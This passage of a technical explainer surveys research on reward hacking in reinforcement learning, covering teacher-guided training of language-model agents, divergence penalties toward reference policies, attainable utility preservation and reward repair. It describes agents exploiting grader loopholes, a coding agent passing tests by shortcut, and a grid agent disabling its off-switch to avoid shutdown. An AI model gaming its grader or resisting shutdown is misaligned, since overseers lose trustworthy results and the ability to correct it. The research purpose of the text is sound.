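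A robot that still drops the block by chance at 1% of steps will drop it on about one trip in 13, so it will soon have examples to learn from. If the rate is only one step in 100,000, it will drop the block on about one trip in 12,500, and the good behaviour could last for a long time. The teacher's influence therefore lasts under Reward B only while the robot explores very little, and further training or renewed exploration could undo it.

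Some hacks are harder to find by chance. In the Camera Dropbox task, the agent gains nothing from blocking the camera unless it then pushes in the second box. A learner that starts from good behaviour might not try the whole sequence for a long time, but once it did, the sequence would still earn more reward than good behaviour.

Even with a correct reward, a policy that starts well can lose its early advantage. Uchendu and colleagues trained a policy to a moderate level, gave it a new, untrained critic and continued training. The critic's early estimates were a poor guide to which actions were good, so the policy lost much of what it had learned and its performance fell. With a correct reward, the critic's estimates can improve and training can recover the lost behaviour. A more accurate critic doesn't help when the reward is misaligned, because it only makes the wrong behaviour easier to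 find.

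## Does a teacher help language-model agents, and when should it stop?

On a long task, a language-model agent may fail every attempt in a group, and GRPO then has no gradient. A teacher can supply the missing signal, as it did for robots. The VLAJS experiment left open whether removing the teacher mattered, but several experiments with language-model agents compare permanent teachers with temporary ones.

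### Grading every token

Most of these experiments use on-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) applied to text. The student writes the whole attempt itself. The teacher, another language model, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or word fragment) at that point in the student's text. The token's score is

A_teacher = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

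If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is log 3 = 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If those probabilities are instead 0.5 and 0.1, the score is −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. The average score is zero only when the two models agree, so a student trained on this score alone learns to copy its teacher.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from an AI company, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won. It compares on-policy distillation to having an expert grade every move. Distillation can take much less computing. The guide cites results from the developers of the Qwen models, who tried both methods on a student model that scored 55.0% on a mathematics test. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation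 raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours.

However, the formula contains no reward. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) points out that the formula measures how far the student is from the teacher, not whether either is right. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and does not account for melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong answer, because that answer is predictable from the reasoning before it.

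*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) measured how often this happens. It examined only the tokens of final answers to mathematics problems, and counted an error when the teacher favoured a wrong answer or disfavoured a right one. The error rate was 30.6% for a teacher with 4 billion parameters and 50.6% for one with 235 billion. The paper attributes the difference to a small student's attempts looking less and less like anything the larger teacher would write. Final answers are probably an unusually hard case, because a wrong one often follows naturally from an earlier mistake.

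Thinking Machines calls the teacher's score "unhackable", but only as judged by the teacher. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports one setting in which the teacher gave high scores to rare, faulty responses, and training made those responses common.

### A weight that follows the gap

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, combine on-policy distillation with GRPO and reduce the teacher's influence as the student catches up. Their method, GATS, gives the teacher's score the weight

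λ = max(1 − M_student / M_teacher, 0)

M_student is the student's average success rate over its last five training updates. M_teacher is the teacher's average success rate over the last five updates of its own training, and it stays fixed. Once M_student reaches M_teacher, GATS permanently withdraws the teacher, even if the student later gets worse.

Suppose the teacher's success rate is 60% and the student's is 15%, so λ = 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. The student writes the token from the first example, which has a teacher score of 1.10. If all eight attempts in the group fail, the reward contributes nothing and the token's advantage is 0.75 × 1.10 = 0.82. If the token belongs to the group's only successful attempt, the reward adds 2.65, for a total of 3.47. When the student's success rate rises to 45%, λ falls to 0.25 and the teacher contributes 0.27, and at 60% the teacher contributes nothing.

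The teachers in these experiments were smaller than their students. Huang and colleagues first trained each teacher with GRPO, then trained the student on the same tasks for 150 updates. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (science experiments in text form). The next table shows success rates for a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. "New" marks tests in settings or on tasks that training didn't include.

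| | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 53.65% | 60.42% | 63.80% | 12.76% | 13.80% |
| Student, reward alone | 63.02% | 73.70% | 61.20% | 38.02% | 28.91% |
| Student, permanent teacher | 55.21% | 46.09% | 61.20% | 18.49% | 14.58% |
| Student, preset schedule | 75.00% | 56.51% | 68.49% | 27.34% | 21.09% |
| Student, GATS | 84.38% | 78.12% | 76.30% | 48.44% | 36.98% |

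The preset schedule comes from *ATOD* (2026), which reduces the teacher's weight over a period that the developers choose in advance. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger student and with a larger teacher. These are the averages over the five tests:

| | 1.5B teacher, 7B student | 1.5B teacher, 14B student | 3B teacher, 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 40.89% | 40.89% | 50.78% |
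| Student, reward alone | 52.97% | 61.93% | 52.97% |
| Student, permanent teacher | 39.11% | 40.94% | 51.20% |
| Student, preset schedule | 49.69% | 47.66% | 61.20% |
| Student, GATS | 64.84% | 66.30% | 64.74% |

In all three cases, the student with a permanent teacher finished within two points of that teacher. For the 14-billion-parameter student, that score was 21 points lower than with training on the reward alone. GATS had the highest average each time, but its advantage over the reward alone was smallest for the largest student, and almost zero for that student on ScienceWorld.

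A small teacher also takes little compute. With the 3-billion-parameter teacher, Huang and colleagues compared success rates during training after the same number of GPU-hours, including those spent on the teacher. GATS had a success rate 13 points higher than training with the reward alone on ALFWorld and WebShop, and 18 points higher on ScienceWorld.

### How solid is the advantage?

Each success rate is an average of three evaluations of 128 episodes, all using the same trained model. The variation among them therefore doesn't measure how much the success rate would change if the researchers trained the model again. The two comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter student also share a single reward-only run, so if that run was unlucky, both gains are too large.

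Another experiment suggests that results may vary a lot between training runs. Huang and colleagues replaced GATS with a weight that fell steadily to zero over 20, 40, 60 or 80 updates. On ScienceWorld, the students reached 47.14%, 29.69%, 45.05% and 44.01% respectively. There is no obvious reason for 40 updates to be so much worse than both 20 and 60, so chance differences between runs are a plausible explanation.

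The 20-update schedule averaged 68.32% across the three environments, close to the 69.70% for GATS. A well-chosen preset schedule may work about as well as GATS, but the researchers found this one only by trying several. A schedule that declined steadily and ended when GATS had withdrawn its teacher averaged 63.89%, so the stopping time alone may not explain the result.

### When help turns into a drag

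Huang and colleagues chose their formula after measuring how a teacher's usefulness changes as the student improves. They took eight versions of a 3-billion-parameter student, from weak to strong, and trained each for 15 more updates on ALFWorld, once with the reward alone and once with the same 1.5-billion-parameter teacher added at a fixed weight.

| Student at the start, compared with the teacher | Student trained with the teacher, compared with reward alone |
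|---|---|
| 41.3 points behind | 14.1 points higher |
| 31.7 points behind | 6.0 points higher |
| 19.0 points behind | 5.2 points higher |
| 14.3 points behind | 3.4 points higher |
| 9.6 points behind | 2.2 points higher |
| 0.8 points ahead | 3.0 points lower |
| 4.0 points ahead | 11.7 points lower |
| 9.9 points ahead | 20.8 points lower |

The teacher went from helping to hurting at about the point where the student caught up with it. Huang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish the best time to withdraw a teacher in general.

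A student can surpass its teacher's success rate, however. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, a student began at 14.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. It learned from a teacher of the same size that scored 20.5%, and ended up scoring higher than the teacher.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *RetireOPD* that even a permanent teacher can be better than none. Their teacher is the same size as the student, but they give it written tips about the task and train it to use them. On ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter student reached 75.0% with the reward alone, 82.8% with a permanent teacher and 93.8% when they removed the teacher partway through training. The permanent teacher also helped at the other two model sizes and on WebShop.

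One difference is the teacher's weight, which was 0.01 here and 1 for the permanent teacher in the GATS experiments. Yu and colleagues show why this matters. Let g be the direction in which the student's parameters should move to raise the expected reward, and h the direction that would increase its disagreement with the teacher. One small update of size η changes the expected reward by about

η(‖g‖² − λ g·h)

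Early in training, earning more reward usually makes the student more like the teacher, so g·h is negative and the teacher speeds up learning. Later, the student can earn more reward by departing from the teacher, so g·h is positive and the teacher slows learning down. This slowdown is proportional to the teacher's weight, λ, so a teacher with a small weight does less harm. But Yu and colleagues' teacher was also much stronger relative to its student, and the two sets of experiments don't separate the effect of the teacher's weight from that of its relative strength.

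RetireOPD removes the teacher once the student's disagreement with it has stopped shrinking and the student has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate. Using only one condition gave 89.0% on ALFWorld instead of 93.8%. Other thresholds gave between 89.1% and 91.4%, so the exact settings matter less than removing the teacher at some point.

### A teacher that only shares out the credit

A teacher may not have to stop if its signal has the right form. Chen and Pang (2026), in *Residual Advantage*, use the reward to determine how good a whole response is and the teacher to determine which tokens get the credit. They work on mathematics problems, where a program called a verifier checks the final answer.

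For each token v that the student could write next, they take the difference between the teacher's probability and the student's, d(v) = q(v) − p(v). The token a that the student actually wrote then gets the local advantage

A_local = d(a) − Σ p(v) d(v)

The local advantage compares the chosen token with the student's usual choices. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and writes the second. The teacher gives that token 0.28, slightly less than the student did, so on-policy distillation would discourage it with a score of −0.07. If the teacher gives the first token 0.35 and the third 0.37, the student avoided the third token, which it normally overrates, and the local advantage is +0.021. If the teacher gives them 0.07 and 0.65, the student passed over the third token, which the teacher favors, and the local advantage is −0.063.

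The final advantage of each token is

A = A_verifier + λ(A_local − average of A_local over the response)

with λ = 10. The teacher's part averages zero over the response, so the average advantage is always the verifier's. When every attempt in a group fails, that average is zero, but individual tokens can still have positive or negative advantages. The teacher's part also shrinks as the two models come to agree. In one run its average size fell from about 0.43 to 0.30 with no change in λ.

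Chen and Pang trained students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with two reinforcement learning algorithms, and tested them on three problem sets with two measures of success. Adding the teacher improved all 24 results. Each result is an average over three separate training runs, which makes this firmer evidence than repeated tests of one model, although the 24 results aren't independent. The next table gives the smaller student's average accuracy with REINFORCE++, one of the two algorithms.

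| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 25.67% |
| Teacher alone | 27.45% |
| Verifier plus ordinary distillation | 26.14% |
| Teacher first, then verifier | 28.39% |
| Residual Advantage | 29.25% |
| Residual Advantage plus the teacher's preferred tokens | 27.18% |

Training on the teacher's signal first and the reward afterwards worked better than adding the two together, which fits the argument that the teacher should be temporary. But Residual Advantage, which keeps the teacher throughout, did slightly better than both.

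The last row comes from a test of whether more guidance is always better. Chen and Pang trained the student as if it had written the teacher's favourite token wherever that token differed from both the student's favourite and the one the student had written. This raised the accuracy of a student that learned from the teacher alone, but only by 0.30 points. It lowered the accuracy of students that learned from the verifier alone by 0.38 to 1.76 points, with larger losses at higher weights, and that of Residual Advantage by about 2 points at every weight they tried. They suggest that prescribing tokens reduces the exploration that reinforcement learning needs, but the change altered several things at once, so the cause is uncertain.

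In a further variant, Chen and Pang also trained the teacher on the student's attempts, using the verifier's verdicts. The students gained another 1.0 to 1.5 points, while the teachers became slightly worse at solving the problems themselves.

### Letting the teacher write part of the answer

If the student's reasoning has gone wrong, grading its tokens may not show it how to recover. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that at such points a teacher often splits its probability between continuing the mistaken reasoning and starting a correction with a word such as "Wait". Whichever the teacher gives more probability, the rest of the student's attempt still follows the mistaken reasoning.

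PIVOT therefore lets the teacher write part of some attempts. For each problem, the student makes six attempts alone and two with help. In a helped attempt, the student writes 512 tokens, the teacher writes up to 4,096 more (the limit for logic games), and the student finishes. The reward applies to the whole attempt. An additional loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities in the part the teacher wrote, and the weight on this loss falls to zero during training.

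The researchers tested PIVOT on hard versions of three logic games that the student, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, almost never solved at first. In one of them, Survo, the player fills a grid with numbers so that the rows and columns add up correctly.

| Training method | Survo | Minesweeper | Kakurasu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0.05% | 1.94% | 0.00% |
| Teacher writes the opening, no matching loss (POPE) | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
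| Copy the teacher's solutions, then use the reward | 39.77% | 13.44% | 1.38% |
| Teacher grades the student's own tokens (KDRL) | 41.68% | 13.88% | 2.93% |
| PIVOT | 72.90% | 25.44% | 8.38% |

PIVOT averaged 35.6% across the games, compared with 19.5% for KDRL, the next-best method. Even giving POPE openings from correct solutions raised its Survo score only to 0.14%. Adding a matching loss to the openings raised the score to 59.05%. A student that always starts from a good opening learns how to finish but gets no training in writing the opening. Jump-start learning avoids this problem for robots by handing control to the student earlier and earlier.

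Letting the student begin also helped. When Yang and colleagues replaced the student's first 512 tokens with the teacher's, performance on Minesweeper fell substantially, even though the teacher is the better player. The student evidently learns more from corrections to its own reasoning. But in a version of PIVOT with a different matching loss, delaying the teacher until 2,048 tokens lowered Minesweeper success from 19.25% to 12.50%, and more attempts ran out of space before reaching an answer.

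PIVOT succeeded, but Chen and Pang found that prescribing the teacher's tokens does harm. One possible reason for the difference is that their method inserted single tokens without showing the student what should come next, while PIVOT's teacher writes a long, connected passage. Another is that a student that almost never succeeds has little useful exploration to lose.

Yang and colleagues' results on mathematics fit the second explanation. On problems like those in training, the reward alone raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score from 5.04% to 20.70%, and PIVOT raised it to 23.05%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the student already scored 60.89%. PIVOT added 1.35 points, while KDRL, which keeps the teacher's weight constant, lowered the score by 11.78 points.

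### What if the grader is wrong?

All these experiments use sparse outcome rewards and treat them as correct. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but it means the experiments test teachers only as a remedy for uninformative rewards. Their final tests also use much the same checks as training, so a student that found a way to fool the checks would appear successful.

A misaligned reward could reverse the ranking of the methods. Suppose a teacher honestly completes 60% of tasks, and its student honestly completes 25% but also learns to exploit a flaw in the grader in another 40% of attempts. GATS would record a 65% success rate for the student and, because this exceeds the teacher's 60%, permanently withdraw the teacher. A permanent teacher would keep discouraging the exploit. The pull towards the teacher's level, which lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's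 score by 21 points, would be an advantage if those points came from cheating.

RetireOPD's rule has a similar weakness. It treats a conflict between the teacher and the reward as a sign that the student has outgrown the teacher, but the same conflict would appear if the student began to cheat and the teacher's scores discouraged the cheating.

Other methods use the reward to decide when to rely on the teacher. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, filter the teacher's guidance according to the verifier's result. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) trains only on attempts where the teacher's average score and the verifier's result agree. If a cheating attempt passes the verifier but gets a low score from the teacher, this method discards the attempt, so the policy doesn't learn from the low score. Residual Advantage would use that score,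 but only to redistribute credit within the attempt, whose average advantage would still be positive.

A teacher can discourage a student from cheating only if the teacher doesn't cheat itself. Huang and colleagues trained their teachers on the same reward as their students, as did Yu and colleagues. If that reward had a loophole, the teacher might find it first and teach the student to exploit it.

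Researchers could directly test the effect of removing the teacher on Efroni's coding tasks, which contain planted loopholes. They could train one student with a teacher that solves the tasks honestly, train another with the same teacher for only part of the training, and count how often each student uses the loopholes at the end.

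## Can holding the learner near known behaviour keep a wrong reward in check?

A teacher that stays for the whole of training changes what the learner maximises. Designers who distrust their reward can use this on purpose. They choose a reference policy whose behaviour they already know, such as a language model before reinforcement learning or an imitation of human drivers, and train the learner to maximise

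J(π) − λ × D(π, π_ref)

where D measures how far the learner is from the reference policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the reward, but this penalty is meant to replace it.

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the actions the learner takes. Suppose the reference policy in the block task carries the block to the shelf but accidentally drops it at 1% of steps. Under Reward B, an extra drop and lift eight cells from the shelf is worth 0.27 more than carrying on. With λ = 1, the best policy drops the block there about 1.3% of the time (roughly 0.01 × e^0.27), barely more than the reference policy. With λ = 0.05, it drops the block there more than half the time.

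### A definition that allows for imperfect proxies

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost every proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser definition based on the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

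Reward B qualifies as a proxy for Reward A. If the reference robot always goes straight to the shelf, the two rewards differ only at the first lift, and their correlation is 0.99. But the best policy under Reward B earns a true return of 0, compared with the reference robot's 6.63, so it counts as reward hacking.

Designers can estimate this correlation more easily than they can write down the true reward, because they only need to judge behaviour they can already observe. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a learned reward's mean squared error on that behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.8.

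### When a higher score guarantees real improvement

The correlation also limits how much harm the proxy can do near the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Each gain is the learner's improvement over the reference policy in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. The unit is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures the difference between the two occupancy measures:

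χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ_ref(s, a))² / μ_ref(s, a)

where each μ is scaled to add up to 1, so that it gives shares of the policy's discounted time. For example, χ² is 4 if the learner spends all its time on behaviour that takes up a fifth of the reference policy's time, in the same proportions.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the reference policy. A learner at a distance of χ² from that policy can raise the average error by at most √χ² standard deviations, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

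If the correlation r is 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4 is then guaranteed a true gain of at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.8 but χ² to 16, the bound falls to (1.8 − 0.6 × 4) / 0.8 = −0.75. The second policy may still be better, but its higher proxy gain no longer guarantees any true gain.

The bound suggests penalising √χ² with a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), so the penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. The bound doesn't cover a policy that does something the reference policy never does, because χ² is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct tasks in which some policy improves both rewards, but the bound can't guarantee any improvement.

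### Similar actions, different outcomes

A KL penalty on action probabilities is simpler, but it can miss changes whose effects build up over a long task. Suppose a careless action permanently breaks a machine, and the reference policy takes that action at 1% of steps while the machine works. The learner raises this to 2%. The KL divergence at each of these steps is only 0.004, but at γ = 0.99 the share of discounted time in which the machine works falls from 50% to 34%.

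If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.2%, and γ is 0.999, the working share falls by about the same amount, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller. A proxy that favours the broken machine can therefore outweigh the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, for almost any penalty based on action probabilities, some task has a policy that raises the penalised score but lowers the true reward, so the penalty cannot guarantee an improvement in every task.

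A penalty on the occupancy measure depends on how much time the learner spends with a broken machine, even if only small changes in action led there. The χ² version also penalises rare behaviour more heavily than KL does. If the learner does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, KL uses the logarithm of that ratio, 6.9, while χ² uses the ratio itself.

For a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, since the response is the only action. They differ when a language-model agent uses tools or holds a longer conversation, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

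### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the occupancy penalty by training a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference policy's. They tested this method, ORPO, on three of the environments from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a small language model, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can cheat by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

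The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
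| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tested | 8.54 |

The two penalties differ most clearly in glucose control, where the proxy measures cost and the true reward measures the patient's health risk, the reverse of the earlier experiment. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but it eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The KL penalty on actions did not produce a policy better than the reference policy at any of the 14 strengths tested. The best occupancy penalty closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

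In the traffic task, the action penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalty. The gains for the language model were modest. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answers to the reference model's 52.8% of the time with χ² and 51.5% with KL (medians of five runs). One KL run won only 11.9% of comparisons, which suggests that χ² was more reliable.

These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. Practitioners can't do that, and the results depend heavily on the choice. On the glucose task, the χ² penalty on states and actions scored −164.0 at a twentieth of the best strength and −113.3 at five times it, both worse than the reference policy. In theory, a very strong penalty should hold the learner at the reference policy, so errors in estimating the penalty may have caused the poor score at the higher strength.

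Liu, Sun and Zheng (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, 2026) found a likely source of such errors. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator's loss on the traffic task stayed at around 1.4, about the same as guessing. When they trained the discriminator for longer within each round, its loss fell below 0.2 and the learner spent less time on behaviour the reference policy never showed. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator on the glucose task and found it accurate, so the problem may not have affected every environment.

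### Rare answers with enormous rewards

Limiting KL divergence has a further weakness when errors in the reward can be extremely large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. They prove that a policy can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero if the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that larger errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve.

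The policy almost always behaves like the reference policy but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error. In the table below, the chance of an error above t under the reference policy is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| How often the learner exploits the error | Size of the error | Proxy gain | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers | Over 1,000 | At least 10 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
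| 0.001% of answers | Over 1,000,000 | At least 10 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the learner can keep the same proxy gain while the penalty shrinks to almost nothing. Its other answers are no better than before, so the true reward hardly changes. This might not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the learner's true reward need not fall below the reference policy's.

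Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy has the same weakness. A χ² penalty would heavily penalise both policies in the heavy-tailed column, where χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million. More generally, a small χ² rules out a large proxy gain if the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy is finite.

Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then mostly go to mediocre answers that happen to be overrated, even though the errors average zero.

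In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for unusual high-scoring text also found little to exploit. Giving the best text from this search in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are now old.

Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new fault. For example, profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and if an agent's reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, the agent has no reason to avoid a much larger one. A pass-or-fail grader already has a fixed range, so a heavy tail can't cause failure there, but the agent can still learn to fool the grader.

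### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO subtracts a penalty from one proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find this worst case exactly:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the two policies with a correlation of 0.8, the guarantees rise from 0.375 and −0.75 to 0.41 and −0.70. The old and new bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new one doesn't certify any additional policies, but it gives the learner a more accurate measure of the worst case to maximise.

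In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the new method had better worst-case results than ORPO and was competitive on the true reward. Some of the policies visited states and actions that the reference policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit. Liu and colleagues left those episodes out of the worst-case scores and reported separately how much time the policies spent there, so the scores omit the behaviour for which the method's guarantees are weakest.

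Liu and colleagues also avoided using the true reward to tune the method. For each environment, they tried several values of r and kept the policy with the best expected worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This is more realistic than ORPO's tuning, but r is still an assumption about a true reward that nobody has specified, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it.

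Preparing for every possible reward can make a policy too cautious, since many of those rewards are absurd. A second version of the method therefore considers only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Designers can use the worst-case weights to see which parts of the reward the policy could exploit. This version did best when the researchers measured the worst case using the same features, but its performance declined when the test included features missing from training, while the general version was hardly affected.

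### Keeping other goals within reach

A designer without a good reference policy can compare the learner's actions with doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals:

reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

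Each Qᵢ is the best return the agent could still get under auxiliary reward i. Suppose three such returns would be 10, 8 and 6 if the agent did nothing, and 7, 8 and 3 if it pushed a crate into a corner. The changes add up to 6 and the do-nothing returns add up to 24, so at λ = 0.67, the value used in the experiments, the penalty for the push is 0.67 × 6/24, or about 0.17.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to be related to what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and as few as five stopped the agent from wedging a crate in a corner on the way to its goal. Many different goals evidently depend on the same things, such as being able to move the crate, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue a few random goals often preserves its ability to pursue the intended one too.

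The tests used five small grids, each with a side effect that the reward ignored. A version of the method that planned ahead got the best outcome on all five, while an ordinary learner did so on only two. A version that learned from experience without planning failed on one grid, where it disabled its off-switch. The shutdown would have come two steps later, so comparing single actions missed most of the effect.

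The details of the penalty also mattered. An agent penalised only for losses of ability disabled the off-switch too, because avoiding shutdown increases what an agent can do. Another agent was penalised for making the world differ from how it would have been if the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be destroyed, because the vase would have been destroyed without it.

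This method would do little to correct Reward B. Dropping the block is easy to undo, so its penalty would be small. Delivery ends the episode and makes every other goal unreachable, so it receives the largest penalty, λ. The method is better suited to preventing irreversible damage while designers find and correct the fault in their reward.

### What restraint costs

The same property that lets attainable utility preservation prevent damage can also keep the agent from finishing its task. On Turner's grids, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent effectively received 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

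Tying the learner to a reference policy has a similar drawback. In the pandemic task, the best penalty of any kind scored −10.24, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference policy (−12.26) and training on the true reward (−2.65), probably because good behaviour there was too different from the reference policy's. The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues has the same limitation. The guaranteed true gain is at most half of √χ² at a correlation of 0.8, and about 15% of √χ² at 0.3. For a large guaranteed gain, the learner must move far from the reference policy and still gain proxy reward at nearly the highest possible rate.

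If the reference policy is already close to the best one, staying near it sacrifices little performance, but there is also less need to train. A weak reference policy leaves more room for improvement, but staying near it makes that improvement harder to reach. A weak policy can still help designers repair the reward itself.

These penalties measure how unusual a behaviour is, and good new behaviour can be just as unusual as a hack. The coding agent, for example, solves a task honestly in 1% of attempts and gets past the grader with a shortcut in another 20%. If this agent is the reference policy, always solving the task honestly has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6, and always using the shortcut has a KL divergence of log 5 ≈ 1.6. The χ² divergences are 99 and 4. The grader gives both behaviours full marks, so either penalty favours the shortcut.

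## What does it take to correct the reward itself?

Keeping a learner close to known behaviour doesn't correct a fault in its reward. To correct it, designers need information that the reward doesn't already contain about what they want. Some of that information lies in how they chose the reward. Inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts there.

The learner considers many candidates for the true reward. A candidate is more plausible if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the written reward produces in the scenarios where the designers tried it. In a new scenario, the learner can then avoid actions that would be bad under any plausible candidate.

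Suppose the designers tried Reward B with γ at 0.9 and the shelf eight cells away. Delivery was narrowly the best policy, so the robot delivered the block and the designers were satisfied. Now suppose the shelf is one cell farther away.

| Candidate for the true reward | Going straight to the shelf | Lifting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A (only delivery matters) | 3.87 | 0 |
| Reward B (lifting matters too) | 4.87 | 5.26 |

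A robot that takes Reward B literally will lift the block forever. But the designers' trial is consistent with both candidate rewards, because delivery was the best policy under each. A robot that considers them equally likely expects 4.37 from delivering and 2.63 from lifting, so it delivers.

Inverse reward design depends on the robot having behaved as the designers wanted in the trial. With γ at 0.95, the robot lifts the block forever in the trial too. Lifting forever earns nothing under Reward A, so inverse reward design would treat the designers' choice of reward as evidence that they like lifting.

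Designers who see the robot misbehave can adjust its reward in response. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin et al., 2023) describes ITERS, a method that turns a person's feedback on observed behaviour into an extra reward for the next round of training. If the original reward is misaligned, this extra reward can't be potential-based.

### Repair by comparison

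*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which needs only a person's choices between pairs of attempts. It keeps the designers' proxy and learns a correction, g, to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The correction can differ for every combination of state, action and next state. PBRR learns it in rounds:

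1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the proxy itself.
2. Record k attempts by this policy and k attempts by a reference policy, and have a person choose the better attempt in each of the k² pairs.
3. Fit a neural network for g, so that the repaired reward agrees with all the choices collected so far.
4. Start again with the repaired reward.

The fit models the probability that a person prefers an attempt with return G₁ to one with return G₂ as 1 / (1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂))). If the robot trained on Reward B with γ at 0.95 lifts forever, its return is 10.26, while the reference robot's return for delivering the block is 7.63. A person prefers the delivery, but under Reward B the formula gives that choice a probability of only 7%.

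Many corrections would reverse the ranking. To choose among them, PBRR adds two penalties to the usual loss for fitting preferences:

- λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², over pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly
- λ₂ times the average of g(τ)² for the preferred attempt, over pairs that it ranked wrongly

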